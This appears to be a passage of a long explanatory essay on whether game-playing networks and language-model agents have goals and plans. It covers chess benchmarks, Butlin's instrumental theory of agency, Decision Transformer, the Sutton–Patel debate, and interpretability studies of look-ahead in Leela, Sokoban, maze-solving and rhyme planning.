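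Astra's own notes show more about how it plays. ARC Prize describes a shorthand that Astra invented to record objects, rules, coordinates and unfinished plans. One entry gives the turn, the player's position, the direction it faces and that it is carrying nothing. Others list planned changes to several mechanisms in order. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote a program to solve mazes in one game. It then added programs for combat and moving guards, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Astra was therefore building its own simulator of the game, much as Lehrach and colleagues' agent did from recordings and a written description.

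With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that a language-model agent can work out an unstated aim and then pursue it efficiently. But the games are deterministic, and their designers gave them fixed endings for players to discover. ARC Prize itself says they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, where there may be no correct aim to find.

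### Chess and other familiar games

In chess, a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about the aim of the game and how to achieve it, so the difficulty is keeping track of the board. Unlike AlphaZero, which chooses only among legal moves, it can also write an illegal move, such as one with a piece that has already been captured.

*LLM Chess* began in 2024 by testing models against an opponent that picks legal moves at random, and most could barely compete with it. Many lost because they made illegal moves or chose actions that the software didn't recognise. Others drew by reaching the 200-move limit. In one such draw, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini finished slightly ahead on material but never checkmated its opponent. Its moves were good enough to avoid losing, but they don't look much like an attempt to win.

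How the scaffold handles illegal moves can greatly affect results. Suppose each move a model makes has an independent 99% chance of being legal, and a game requires 40 moves from it. If the first illegal move loses, the model has a 67% chance of getting through the game. If it may retry after one illegal move during the game, its chance rises to about 94%. ChessBench LLM, a public ranking, gives models one retry with a message that the move was illegal, and a second illegal move forfeits the game. It also supplies the current position and the list of past moves each time, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct the board from memory.

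Google's Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform where language models play each other, started with stricter conditions. Chessdom reported that in the platform's first chess event, in 2025, models received only text and had no tools, and the software did not check their moves for them. OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition tournament. Because a knockout is a weak test of which model is strongest, the final ranking relies on many more games between every pair of models. When Google published *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ranking, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation. Their written reasoning referred to standard ideas such as king safety and pawn structure.

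These rankings compare language models with each other, so the leader may still be far weaker than a dedicated chess program. Leading models of early 2026 still made some illegal moves, which Stockfish and AlphaZero never do. A chess engine also doesn't have to choose between a good move and a legal one that it can describe correctly. But illegal moves aren't good evidence that a model lacks the goal of winning, because someone playing blindfold chess can badly want to win and still forget where a knight is. The agent's response to its own uncertainty is more relevant. *LLM Chess* lets models ask to see the board before they move, and an agent that asks when it has lost track is taking a step that is useful only because of what it lets the agent do later.

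Language-model agents do better in some games where remembering a board exactly matters less. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's official test, completed Pokémon FireRed from screen images alone and beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. Google has added to its arena the game Werewolf, in which players talk to each other to work out who is secretly on the opposing team. AlphaZero's engineers would need to supply new rules and train a new network for each of these games, and Werewolf would be especially awkward because players make their moves by talking.

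## Whether imitation can produce goals

Language models get most of their abilities from predicting text that people wrote. If imitation can't produce goals, a language model that appears to have them either got them from later training or doesn't have them. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that a system can become an agent with goals through training on reward but not through supervised learning, which uses examples that come with the correct output and includes imitation.

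### The instrumental view

Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action. In Dretske's account, a bird's visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in view. The bird's pecking at the pellets is an action if the bird learned to peck when in that state partly because the state correlates with red pellets.

Butlin thinks this theory lets in too much. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, develops an internal pattern that goes along with pictures of pandas, and it learns to answer "panda" because of that link. It meets Dretske's conditions, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Butlin therefore adds a requirement about instrumental value, the worth of an action for what it makes possible later. On the resulting instrumental view, something is an agent if and only if:

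1. Some of its outputs depend selectively on its inputs, because of a process that includes learning.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. It uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function is to promote a specific form of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

Butlin intends this as an account of goals too, so that all agents have goals and nothing else does. His argument about language models has four premises:

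- **P1.** A system has a goal only if it produces outputs because of what they contribute to success over an episode.
- **P2.** It can come to do this only through a process that is sensitive to how its outputs affect its later inputs.
- **P3.** Reinforcement learning is such a process, because the next state depends on the system's action and the learning rule makes use of this.
- **P4.** Next-word prediction is not, because the next word in the training text is the same whatever the model predicts.

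It follows that systems trained on reward can have goals, while a bare text predictor has none. P4 is hard to deny as a description of the training. Most of the dispute is about P2, because imitating an agent might instil the same dispositions as training on reward does.

### How a reward reaches an earlier action

Temporal-difference learning is Butlin's main example of a process that is sensitive to instrumental value. In the version that estimates the value of actions, the program changes Q(s, a) by a fraction α of this error:

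error = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that currently looks best there.

Suppose an agent can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or a key worth nothing. With the key, it can open a chest worth 10 points. All estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. The agent tries the key in its first two games:

| Game | Action | Error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
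| 1 | Take the key | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Open the chest | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| 2 | Take the key | 0 + 5 − 0 = 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | Open the chest | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |

The estimate for the coin can never exceed 1, so the agent now prefers the key, even though taking it has never earned a point. A network that learned by watching someone else take the key would also take it, but its training would have been the same if the chest had been empty.

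### Testing the view on hard cases

AlexNet fails the test because its answers don't affect which image comes next. Even if they did, its training compares each answer only with the correct label for the current image, so it couldn't learn to exploit the effect. Learning from reward isn't always enough to pass. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent on this view, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation it faces next.

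A trained network that no longer learns is still an agent, because its past learning explains what it does now. AlphaZero and AlphaStar therefore keep their goals after training ends. By the same reasoning, they acquired those goals gradually, as learning came to explain more of their behaviour. Butlin argues that looking only at what happens at the moment of choice would make it hard to distinguish AlexNet from DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the score. Both do little reasoning before producing an output, but they produce their outputs for very different reasons.

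On Butlin's view, a planner that gets its model of the environment from a programmer is not an agent, because it hasn't learned anything. This excludes a hand-written chess program, however far ahead it searches, which is an awkward result for a theory of goals. AlphaZero's engineers also gave it the rules, but it learned its values from games in which its own moves helped to determine the later positions. This resembles Monte Carlo control, which estimates an action's value by averaging the total reward that followed it, and which Butlin accepts as sufficient for agency. On this view, AlphaZero is an agent because of the whole cycle of search, self-play and retraining, even though its training loss alone looks like supervised learning.

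The most difficult case is a supervised copy. Suppose engineers record what a reward-trained player does in every situation, then train a second network to do the same. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, even though it makes the same moves. The original learned from the consequences of its moves, but those consequences matter for the copy only because they help to explain where its training data came from. In a well-known thought experiment, a perfect replica of an adult human forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin thinks this replica would not immediately be an agent either.

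### A chess player trained on evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) came close to building such a copy in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. Their model's teacher was Stockfish, which chooses moves by search, whereas Butlin's case involves copying a reward-trained player.

Researchers took 10 million games between people on the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken about 8,864 days to run one at a time. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the evaluations. The largest version had 270 million parameters. To play, the model estimates the value of every legal move and picks the highest-valued one, without searching through continuations.

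Against people on Lichess, this network reached a rating of 2,895 at fast chess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs there it reached only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They also ran a tournament between programs and tested them on 10,000 chess puzzles:

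| Player | Source of training | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | Stockfish's evaluations | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network alone | Self-play | No | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with 400 simulations | Self-play | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network alone | Self-play | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
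| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Evaluations by an earlier Stockfish | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that builds on AlphaZero. The comparison isn't clean, because the networks differ in size and in how much of the game's history they take as input. Still, nobody could tell from playing strength alone whether a network had learned from reward. Memorisation doesn't explain the result, since only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data.

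The network can play poorly in overwhelmingly won positions, where several moves may all have a value close to 100% and it chooses among them somewhat arbitrarily. A smaller version once passed up a checkmate in three moves for one in five. Because the network's input doesn't include its earlier moves, it can switch between winning plans until it draws or even loses. In games against people and programs, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move when the network rated its top five moves as completely winning, so the 2,895 rating includes a little help with finishing games.

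Someone who accepts the instrumental view might have predicted this weakness. A player that learned from its own games would sometimes have drawn winning positions by dithering, and training would then have lowered its estimates for the moves that led to those draws. This network was trained on individual positions in shuffled order, and never on the results of its own games. But the labels also contributed to the problem, because Ruoss and colleagues gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, however long it took. Labels that favoured quicker checkmates might have solved much of the problem without any reward training.

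Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that poses a bigger problem for Butlin's view. It learned to evaluate positions instead of moves. To play, it uses the rules to generate the position after each legal move, then picks the move that leaves the opponent in the worst position. This is goal-directed control, though it looks only one move ahead, and its values come entirely from supervised learning. It also arguably satisfies the instrumental view, because the program learned to evaluate positions and picks moves for the positions they lead to. In tests with small networks, this version solved 77.5% of puzzles, against 83.3% for the version that evaluates moves directly. Most of that gap seems to come from the amount of training data. It would be strange if one of these programs had the goal of winning and the other had no goal.

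### Asking for a high score

Imitation can also take account of consequences if the recordings include them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a network on recorded sequences of the form

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

where R̂ₜ is the total reward from step t to the end of the recording. The network learns to predict each action from what comes before it. At run time, the operator enters the total reward they want, and the software subtracts each reward as it arrives.

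One of their tests was a small grid world called Key-to-Door. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and gets a reward at a door in the last room only if it picked up the key. Chen and colleagues trained several systems on 10,000 recordings of random behaviour:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 3.1% |
| Imitation of all the recordings | 1.6% |
| A temporal-difference method | 13.3% |
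| Decision Transformer, asked for success | 94.6% |
| Imitation of successful recordings only | 95.1% |

A simple calculation shows how a network can learn to succeed from mostly failed attempts. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given the result is

P(a | s, R̂) = P(a | s) × P(R̂ | s, a) / P(R̂ | s)

Suppose half of the random runs pick up the key and 6% of those go on to reach the door, so about 3% of all runs succeed. A plain imitator of these runs also picks up the key half the time. But every successful run picked up the key (0.5 × 0.06 / 0.03 = 1), so a network conditioned on success always picks it up.

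Decision Transformer only partly fits the instrumental view. Its training uses information about what followed each action, but it doesn't promote success, because the network lowers its loss just as much by predicting the actions in a failed run as in a successful one. In some games, including Pong, it achieves almost exactly the score the operator asks for, even when that score is low. Winning is an input goal for this system, as it is for a language-model agent, and Butlin would probably say the system has no goal of its own.

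The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes difficulty with trajectory stitching as the method's central limitation. Suppose one recording has a good opening and a bad finish, another has a bad opening and a good finish, and both pass through the same position in the middle. Temporal-difference learning can combine the two good halves because the value of the good finish passes back through the shared position to the good opening. Decision Transformer has no recording with such a high total reward to imitate, so it may not discover the combination.

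Butlin holds that AlphaStar had no goals after its imitation stage, but the last games it imitated were all wins. That kind of selection can have a large effect. In the Key-to-Door experiment, imitating only the successful runs raised the success rate from about 2% to 95%. Developers can also repeat the process by letting a network act, keeping its successful attempts and training it to imitate those. Each round of training is supervised, but the cycle as a whole is sensitive to consequences and promotes success. Butlin's argument that imitation doesn't produce goals is therefore strongest when the network imitates a fixed set of recordings that nobody has filtered or labelled by result.

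### Does the history matter if the behaviour is the same?

Many people will think that if two networks make the same move in every position, it makes no sense to say that only one of them is trying to win. The intentional stance supports this view, because assuming that a network wants to win predicts the moves of both equally well. The definition in *Agency as a functional kind* depends on a present ability, so how the network acquired that ability is also irrelevant under it.

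Butlin replies that goals bring standards of success, which have to come from somewhere. A heart that fails to pump blood counts as malfunctioning because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped. Not every history of this sort creates a standard. A gas leak may persist because it poisons everyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people isn't its function. Following the philosopher Shea, Butlin accepts that natural selection and learning from feedback create functions. The supervised copy also learned from feedback, so parts of it can have functions. Butlin holds that the system as a whole still has no goal, because its learning didn't depend on the effects of its outputs over an episode.

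Butlin also says that his account isn't meant to capture what it is to have a goal in mind, or the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. An observer who wants to predict the next move has no reason to treat identical players differently. A network's history still helps to predict its behaviour in untested situations, and real copies are rarely perfect, as the dithering chess network shows. But this only makes history evidence about goals, and Butlin needs the stronger claim that having a goal partly consists in having the right history.

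### Learning from people who had goals

Andreas challenges P2 more directly, arguing that a model may learn to infer what the writers of its training text wanted. Decision Transformer provides some indirect support for this. When Chen and colleagues removed its access to earlier steps, its score in Pong fell from 106 to 2.5, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. They suggest that the earlier steps may help the network identify which player it is imitating.

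Butlin allows that a language model might learn to look ahead at possible continuations before choosing a word, but says this wouldn't be agency if it only served to predict the next word. He also describes a hypothetical chatbot that can predict how a user would respond to each thing it might say. That chatbot could act instrumentally if it could also evaluate those possible futures and use the results to choose its reply.

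This concession weakens his argument considerably. If the text comes from people who compare consequences before they act, a network might predict it best by making similar comparisons. The instruction in a prompt could then determine which futures count as good. The training loss doesn't rule this out, since it measures only how good the predictions are, not how the network makes them. Strong play alone doesn't show that the network compares consequences, though. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general-purpose language model, solved 66.5% of Ruoss and colleagues' puzzles, while AlphaZero solved 56.1% using its move probabilities without search. The language model might have done so by looking ahead or by recognising familiar patterns.

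### Models that also train on reward

Butlin's conclusion about text predictors applies to very few of the language models people now use, because developers nearly always add reward training. He mentions InstructGPT, an early example that OpenAI fine-tuned by reinforcement learning to give responses people rated highly, but doesn't say whether it is an agent.

The answer depends on what counts as one action. If each token is an action, each action changes the context for the next, and the reward comes at the end of the reply, so the training is sensitive to instrumental value. If the whole reply is a single action, the model is more like the program choosing between slot machines, because its choice doesn't affect the next prompt. The case for agency is much stronger when developers train a model on long tasks with tools, because each command changes what the model sees next. In *Reinforcement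 Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada describes reinforcement learning algorithms as the basis for agency in artificial systems generally.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel tried to narrow the gap between imitation learning and reinforcement learning (RL) by describing imitation learning as "short horizon RL" in which an episode lasts for one token. This is a reasonable way to think about the mathematics, but it doesn't answer Butlin, because in a one-token episode nothing comes later that the token could help to bring about.

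### Silver and Sutton on experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who helped invent temporal-difference learning, make a related case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitating people can produce competent systems but probably not superhuman ones across many important fields. They expect the next advances to come from agents that learn from the results of their own actions over long periods.

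Their objection extends to some kinds of reward training. When an expert rates a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, the reward reflects the effect the expert expects, not the actual effect, so the assistant can't discover a treatment that works better than experts believe. Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards, which come from the environment, such as exam results or a resting heart rate. A user could still set the goal in words. If someone asks to get fitter, a separate network could turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken.

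The essay is mainly about capability. Sutton made a stronger claim about goals that September in an interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*. He said that having a goal is the essence of intelligence and that language models don't have one. Patel suggested that their goal is to predict the next token. Sutton replied, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." During training, the model's predictions don't influence which tokens it receives. Sutton's objection is essentially Butlin's P4, and it is convincing as a claim about bare text predictors.

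Patel then said that language models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that in mathematics such systems "can have a goal to find the proof". He said that mathematics is closer to ordinary planning, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world from experience. This is a real difference in what the systems know, but having granted that a language model can have the goal of finding a proof, Sutton can no longer say that language models as such lack goals.

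They also disagreed about whether imitation is a good place to start. Patel argued that a model trained by imitation makes reasonable first attempts, so it gets some answers right and can then learn from reward. Sutton answered that prior knowledge has to be about something, and that without a goal there is no right answer for it to be about. He added that animals learn by trial and error and by prediction, and that "squirrels don't go to school". Patel replied that people in the Arctic could never have worked out how to hunt and prepare a seal by reasoning alone, and had to copy their elders. Sutton agreed but called such imitation a small addition to more basic kinds of learning.

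The evidence from games favours Patel on the practical point. An imitator can be a useful starting point for a system that acquires goals, even if the imitation stage has none. AlphaStar did far better with human data than without it, although AlphaZero shows that some games don't require any. AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton present as an early success of learning from experience, began with around 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more.

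Sutton also complained that language models don't learn from what happens to them in use. An unexpected reply from a user doesn't change the model's parameters. Patel pointed out that a model working on a mathematics problem often notices that its approach is failing and tries another. Silver and Sutton's essay supports Patel's point, because it defines a reinforcement learning algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, and it explicitly includes adaptation within the context. By that definition, a language-model agent with fixed parameters can learn from experience during a task, though what it learns may disappear with the context unless the scaffold saves it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* includes the suggestion that a whole system could learn continually even if the language model itself doesn't.

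Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he now says language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

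## Evidence of goals and plans inside trained networks

Butlin allows that a network trained only to imitate might learn to look ahead, and AlphaStar might have learned to do so too. To find out whether a network looks ahead, researchers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Unlike the parameters, the activations change with the input.

### Reading activations and changing them

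Probing tests whether the activations contain some piece of information. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations at one point, and train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict the information from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score for each possible answer k:

score(k) = w(k) · g + b(k)

Here g is the list of activations, w(k) is a list of weights of the same length, and b(k) is a constant. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score.

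An accurate probe can mislead in two ways. A powerful probe may compute the answer itself, so careful studies compare it with a probe that receives only the raw input, or one trained on a network with random parameters. The network may also not use the information that the probe extracts. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the model's output many steps ahead, even though counting in twos doesn't require a plan.

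The other method is intervention: changing the activations while the network runs and seeing whether its behaviour changes accordingly. In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs, such as two slightly different chess positions, and copy some activations from one run into the other. They can also set activations to zero, or steer the network by adding chosen numbers to its activations.

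Intervention gives stronger evidence than probing, because a probe shows only that the activations and the behaviour are correlated. If changing the activations changes the behaviour in the expected way, the network was using them. Interventions need controls too, since a large enough edit can break a network. An edit may also fail to change the behaviour because the network stores the same information somewhere else.

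### Look-ahead in Leela

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied the network that proposes moves, which still has a rating above 2,600 on Lichess. The network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so it's unusually easy to see where it stores information.

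The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version of it doesn't, because these seemed likely to require look-ahead. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square at a time from the changed position into a run on the original. In layer 10, copying the activations for the destination square of White's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), so this would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying those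 for the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

They also found one way information gets from h4 to g6. The network moves information between squares through components called attention heads, and one head often has a strong connection from the later move's square to the earlier one's. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting this connection to zero reduced the log odds by over 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. This had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe could also identify the destination of White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network had random parameters.

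These tests followed a single line of play, so they don't show that the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides evidence that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles it calls "forgotten" and argues that learned priors, roughly the network's general preferences among moves, can override look-ahead in determining the move.

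This version of Leela learned by imitating the results of an earlier Leela's searches, so it is much like the supervised copy that Butlin says is not an agent. It seems to have learned part of the method behind the moves as well as the moves themselves. Butlin could still deny that it has goals, since he thinks a system's training history matters, but imitating a planner can evidently produce look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the same may have happened in Ruoss and colleagues' chess network, which is similar in design and strength.

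### Planned routes in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from reward, with no built-in search or model of the game. The network performs three rounds of internal computation before each action and carries its activations forward to the next action.

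Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They guessed that this network's plans would consist of two directions for each square: the direction, if any, from which the player will next enter it, and the direction, if any, in which the player will next push a box off it. Linear probes with only 160 parameters predicted both far better from the network's activations than from the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

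The network appears to build these routes gradually, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some levels it starts with an obvious route and replaces it if that route is blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five turns, the routes became better predictions of its later moves.

To see whether the routes guide the player, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short solution and a long one. They added a probe's weights for a chosen answer to the activations for a particular square:

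g′ = g + w(k)

The researchers used the probe weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the player solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of a similar size using probes with random weights.

| Route edited | Weights used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
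| The player's own | Trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The player's own | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | Trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network acts on the routes. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples in which the route changes for the better. That evidence does fit with another result from training, in which extra time to compute helped the network solve more levels only once the probes could read its routes reliably. Bush and colleagues also cite work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which networks of this kind improved with more time to compute.

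This result makes it more plausible that AlphaStar, which also has no built-in search, learned to plan. But a plan in StarCraft would be much harder to recognise than a set of arrows on an 8×8 grid. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a simplified Pac-Man and in a network with a different design, but leave open whether agents learn to plan in environments generally.

### Moving the apparent goal in a maze

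In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a representation of the destination inside a network. The network had learned through rewards to reach a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right part of the maze during training. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

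Three distances in the maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the length of the path. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues different goals in different circumstances.

About halfway through the network, high values in 11 of the 128 grids of activations mark the position of the cheese. Setting one of the 32,768 activations at that stage to a high value often made the network head for the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. Replacing all 11 grids with those from another maze could also change the network's most likely action at the point where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. The action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place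 in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

The researchers could redirect the network only partially. They measured how likely it was to go directly to a chosen square, using the geometric mean of its probabilities for each step on the way. This measure averaged 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they didn't find.

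The edits may have made the network respond as if the cheese were somewhere else, rather than giving it a new goal. Similarly, holding a match near a thermostat's thermometer changes what the thermostat does, but not the temperature it is set to. Another experiment supports this reading. Mini and colleagues calculated how the presence of cheese changes the activations, then subtracted that difference. The network became much less likely to go to the cheese, but they found that the subtraction was often equivalent to stopping the network from detecting the cheese.

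### A language-model agent in grid worlds

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The prompt contains a complete grid as text and an instruction to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. The model reasons in writing, chooses one move, and receives the updated grid.

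The model chose one of the best available moves 97.3% of the time on 7×7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15×15 grids. The figure was 100% in grids without obstacles but 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model wasn't just relying on a preference for certain directions.

In one version, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with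 the goal in the prompt.

Probes could reconstruct a rough map of the grid from the activations just before the model began to reason. On 11×11 grids, a probe that was itself a small neural network identified 75.7% of the squares, compared with only 39.1% for a linear probe. The need for a more powerful probe makes it harder to be sure how much of the map was already in the model. The maps showed walls poorly, but they placed the agent and the goal less than two steps from their true positions on average, even on the largest grids.

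After reasoning, the model's surroundings were harder to decode from its activations, and its next move was easier to decode. The accuracy of the maps fell from about 75% before reasoning to 60% after it, while a probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5% (guessing would give 25%). For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before reasoning were more informative, though the probe got only 7.3% of five-move sequences entirely right, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The loss of long-range information in the activations may not matter much to the agent, since it can also put a plan in its written reasoning.

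The maps could explain some of the mistakes, since on average about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the map the probe reconstructed. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. But at every grid size, the model's moves fit the real grid better than the reconstructed one, so the model was probably using information that the probe missed.

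Interventions didn't show that the model uses these maps. The researchers copied in activations from runs where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Copying them at any one of three layers never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying them at all layers at once did change its moves, including when the researchers copied the activations for the text describing the grid. But that is close to giving the model a different grid, so it reveals little about how the model represents its goal.

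### Planned rhymes

Experiments with poetry provide better causal evidence of planning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found activations representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these activations changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. However, they found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

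Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning, which is planning that a model doesn't write down. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but this isn't backward planning if the model would have written "is" next without that representation.

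One study tested Qwen-3 models, a family of open language models, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to anticipate "accountant" to know that the next word is "an" and not "a". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently. Suppressing the activations that represent the planned word made the models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening those activations fivefold helped models that had got it wrong. On rhyming couplets, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance but showed little sign of backward planning.

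Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a probe can mislead by detecting information that a model barely uses. In the largest model they tested from each of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Replacing those activations with ones from a poem that called for a different rhyme made Gemma-3-27B write the other rhyme in up to 63% of completions, although this estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts. The same change had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models kept relying on the last word of the first line, so a model could refer back to "fright" when writing "night".

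*What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar difference between smaller models. Changing the rhyme at the line break works in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Model size isn't the whole explanation, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model doesn't use the line break this way either.

The rabbit example is also relevant to Butlin's argument, because the model chose "starving" for what it made possible later, the word "rabbit". This is close to his idea of instrumental value. But people write poems this way too, so a model could have learned it by imitating them. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so the example can't show which stage of training produced this behavior.

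### Plans, destinations and habits

The studies found different things in different networks, and only some of them amount to a plan:

| Network | What researchers could read | Whether editing it changed behaviour | Most cautious description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | Its own next move after the opponent's reply | Yes, in difficult puzzles | Look-ahead that habit can override |
| Sokoban player | Routes for itself and the boxes | Yes, over whole levels | A plan of many steps |
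| Maze network | Position of the cheese | Partly | A represented destination |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Rough positions and the next few moves | Not at any single layer tested | A represented destination and next step, with their use unproven |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | The word that will end the line | Yes, in most of the poems tested | A represented outcome that shapes earlier words |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | The coming rhyme | Hardly at all at the line break | Rhyming by looking back |

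So far, the evidence of plans with many steps is clearer in game agents than in language models. This may be partly because game agents are easier to study. The Leela, Sokoban and maze networks arrange their activations roughly like the board, so researchers knew where to look. Jenner and colleagues also chose positions that were likely to require look-ahead. The language-model studies cover short poems, single sentences and small grids, mostly in models much smaller than those behind current commercial agents. None of these studies followed an agent through a long task with tools.

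The evidence for plans is also stronger than the evidence for goals. To test directly for goal-directed control, researchers would have to change how much an outcome is worth to the network, leave its other information unchanged, and check whether its plans change to match. The Sokoban edits changed the route to solving a level but not the value of solving it, and the maze edits may have changed only the network's information about where the cheese was. Anyone can try a version of this test on a language-model agent by prompting it to lose instead of win. If the agent then plays to lose, the prompt may have changed how much each outcome is worth to it, or the agent may have switched to a different set of learned habits.

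## How stable the goals are

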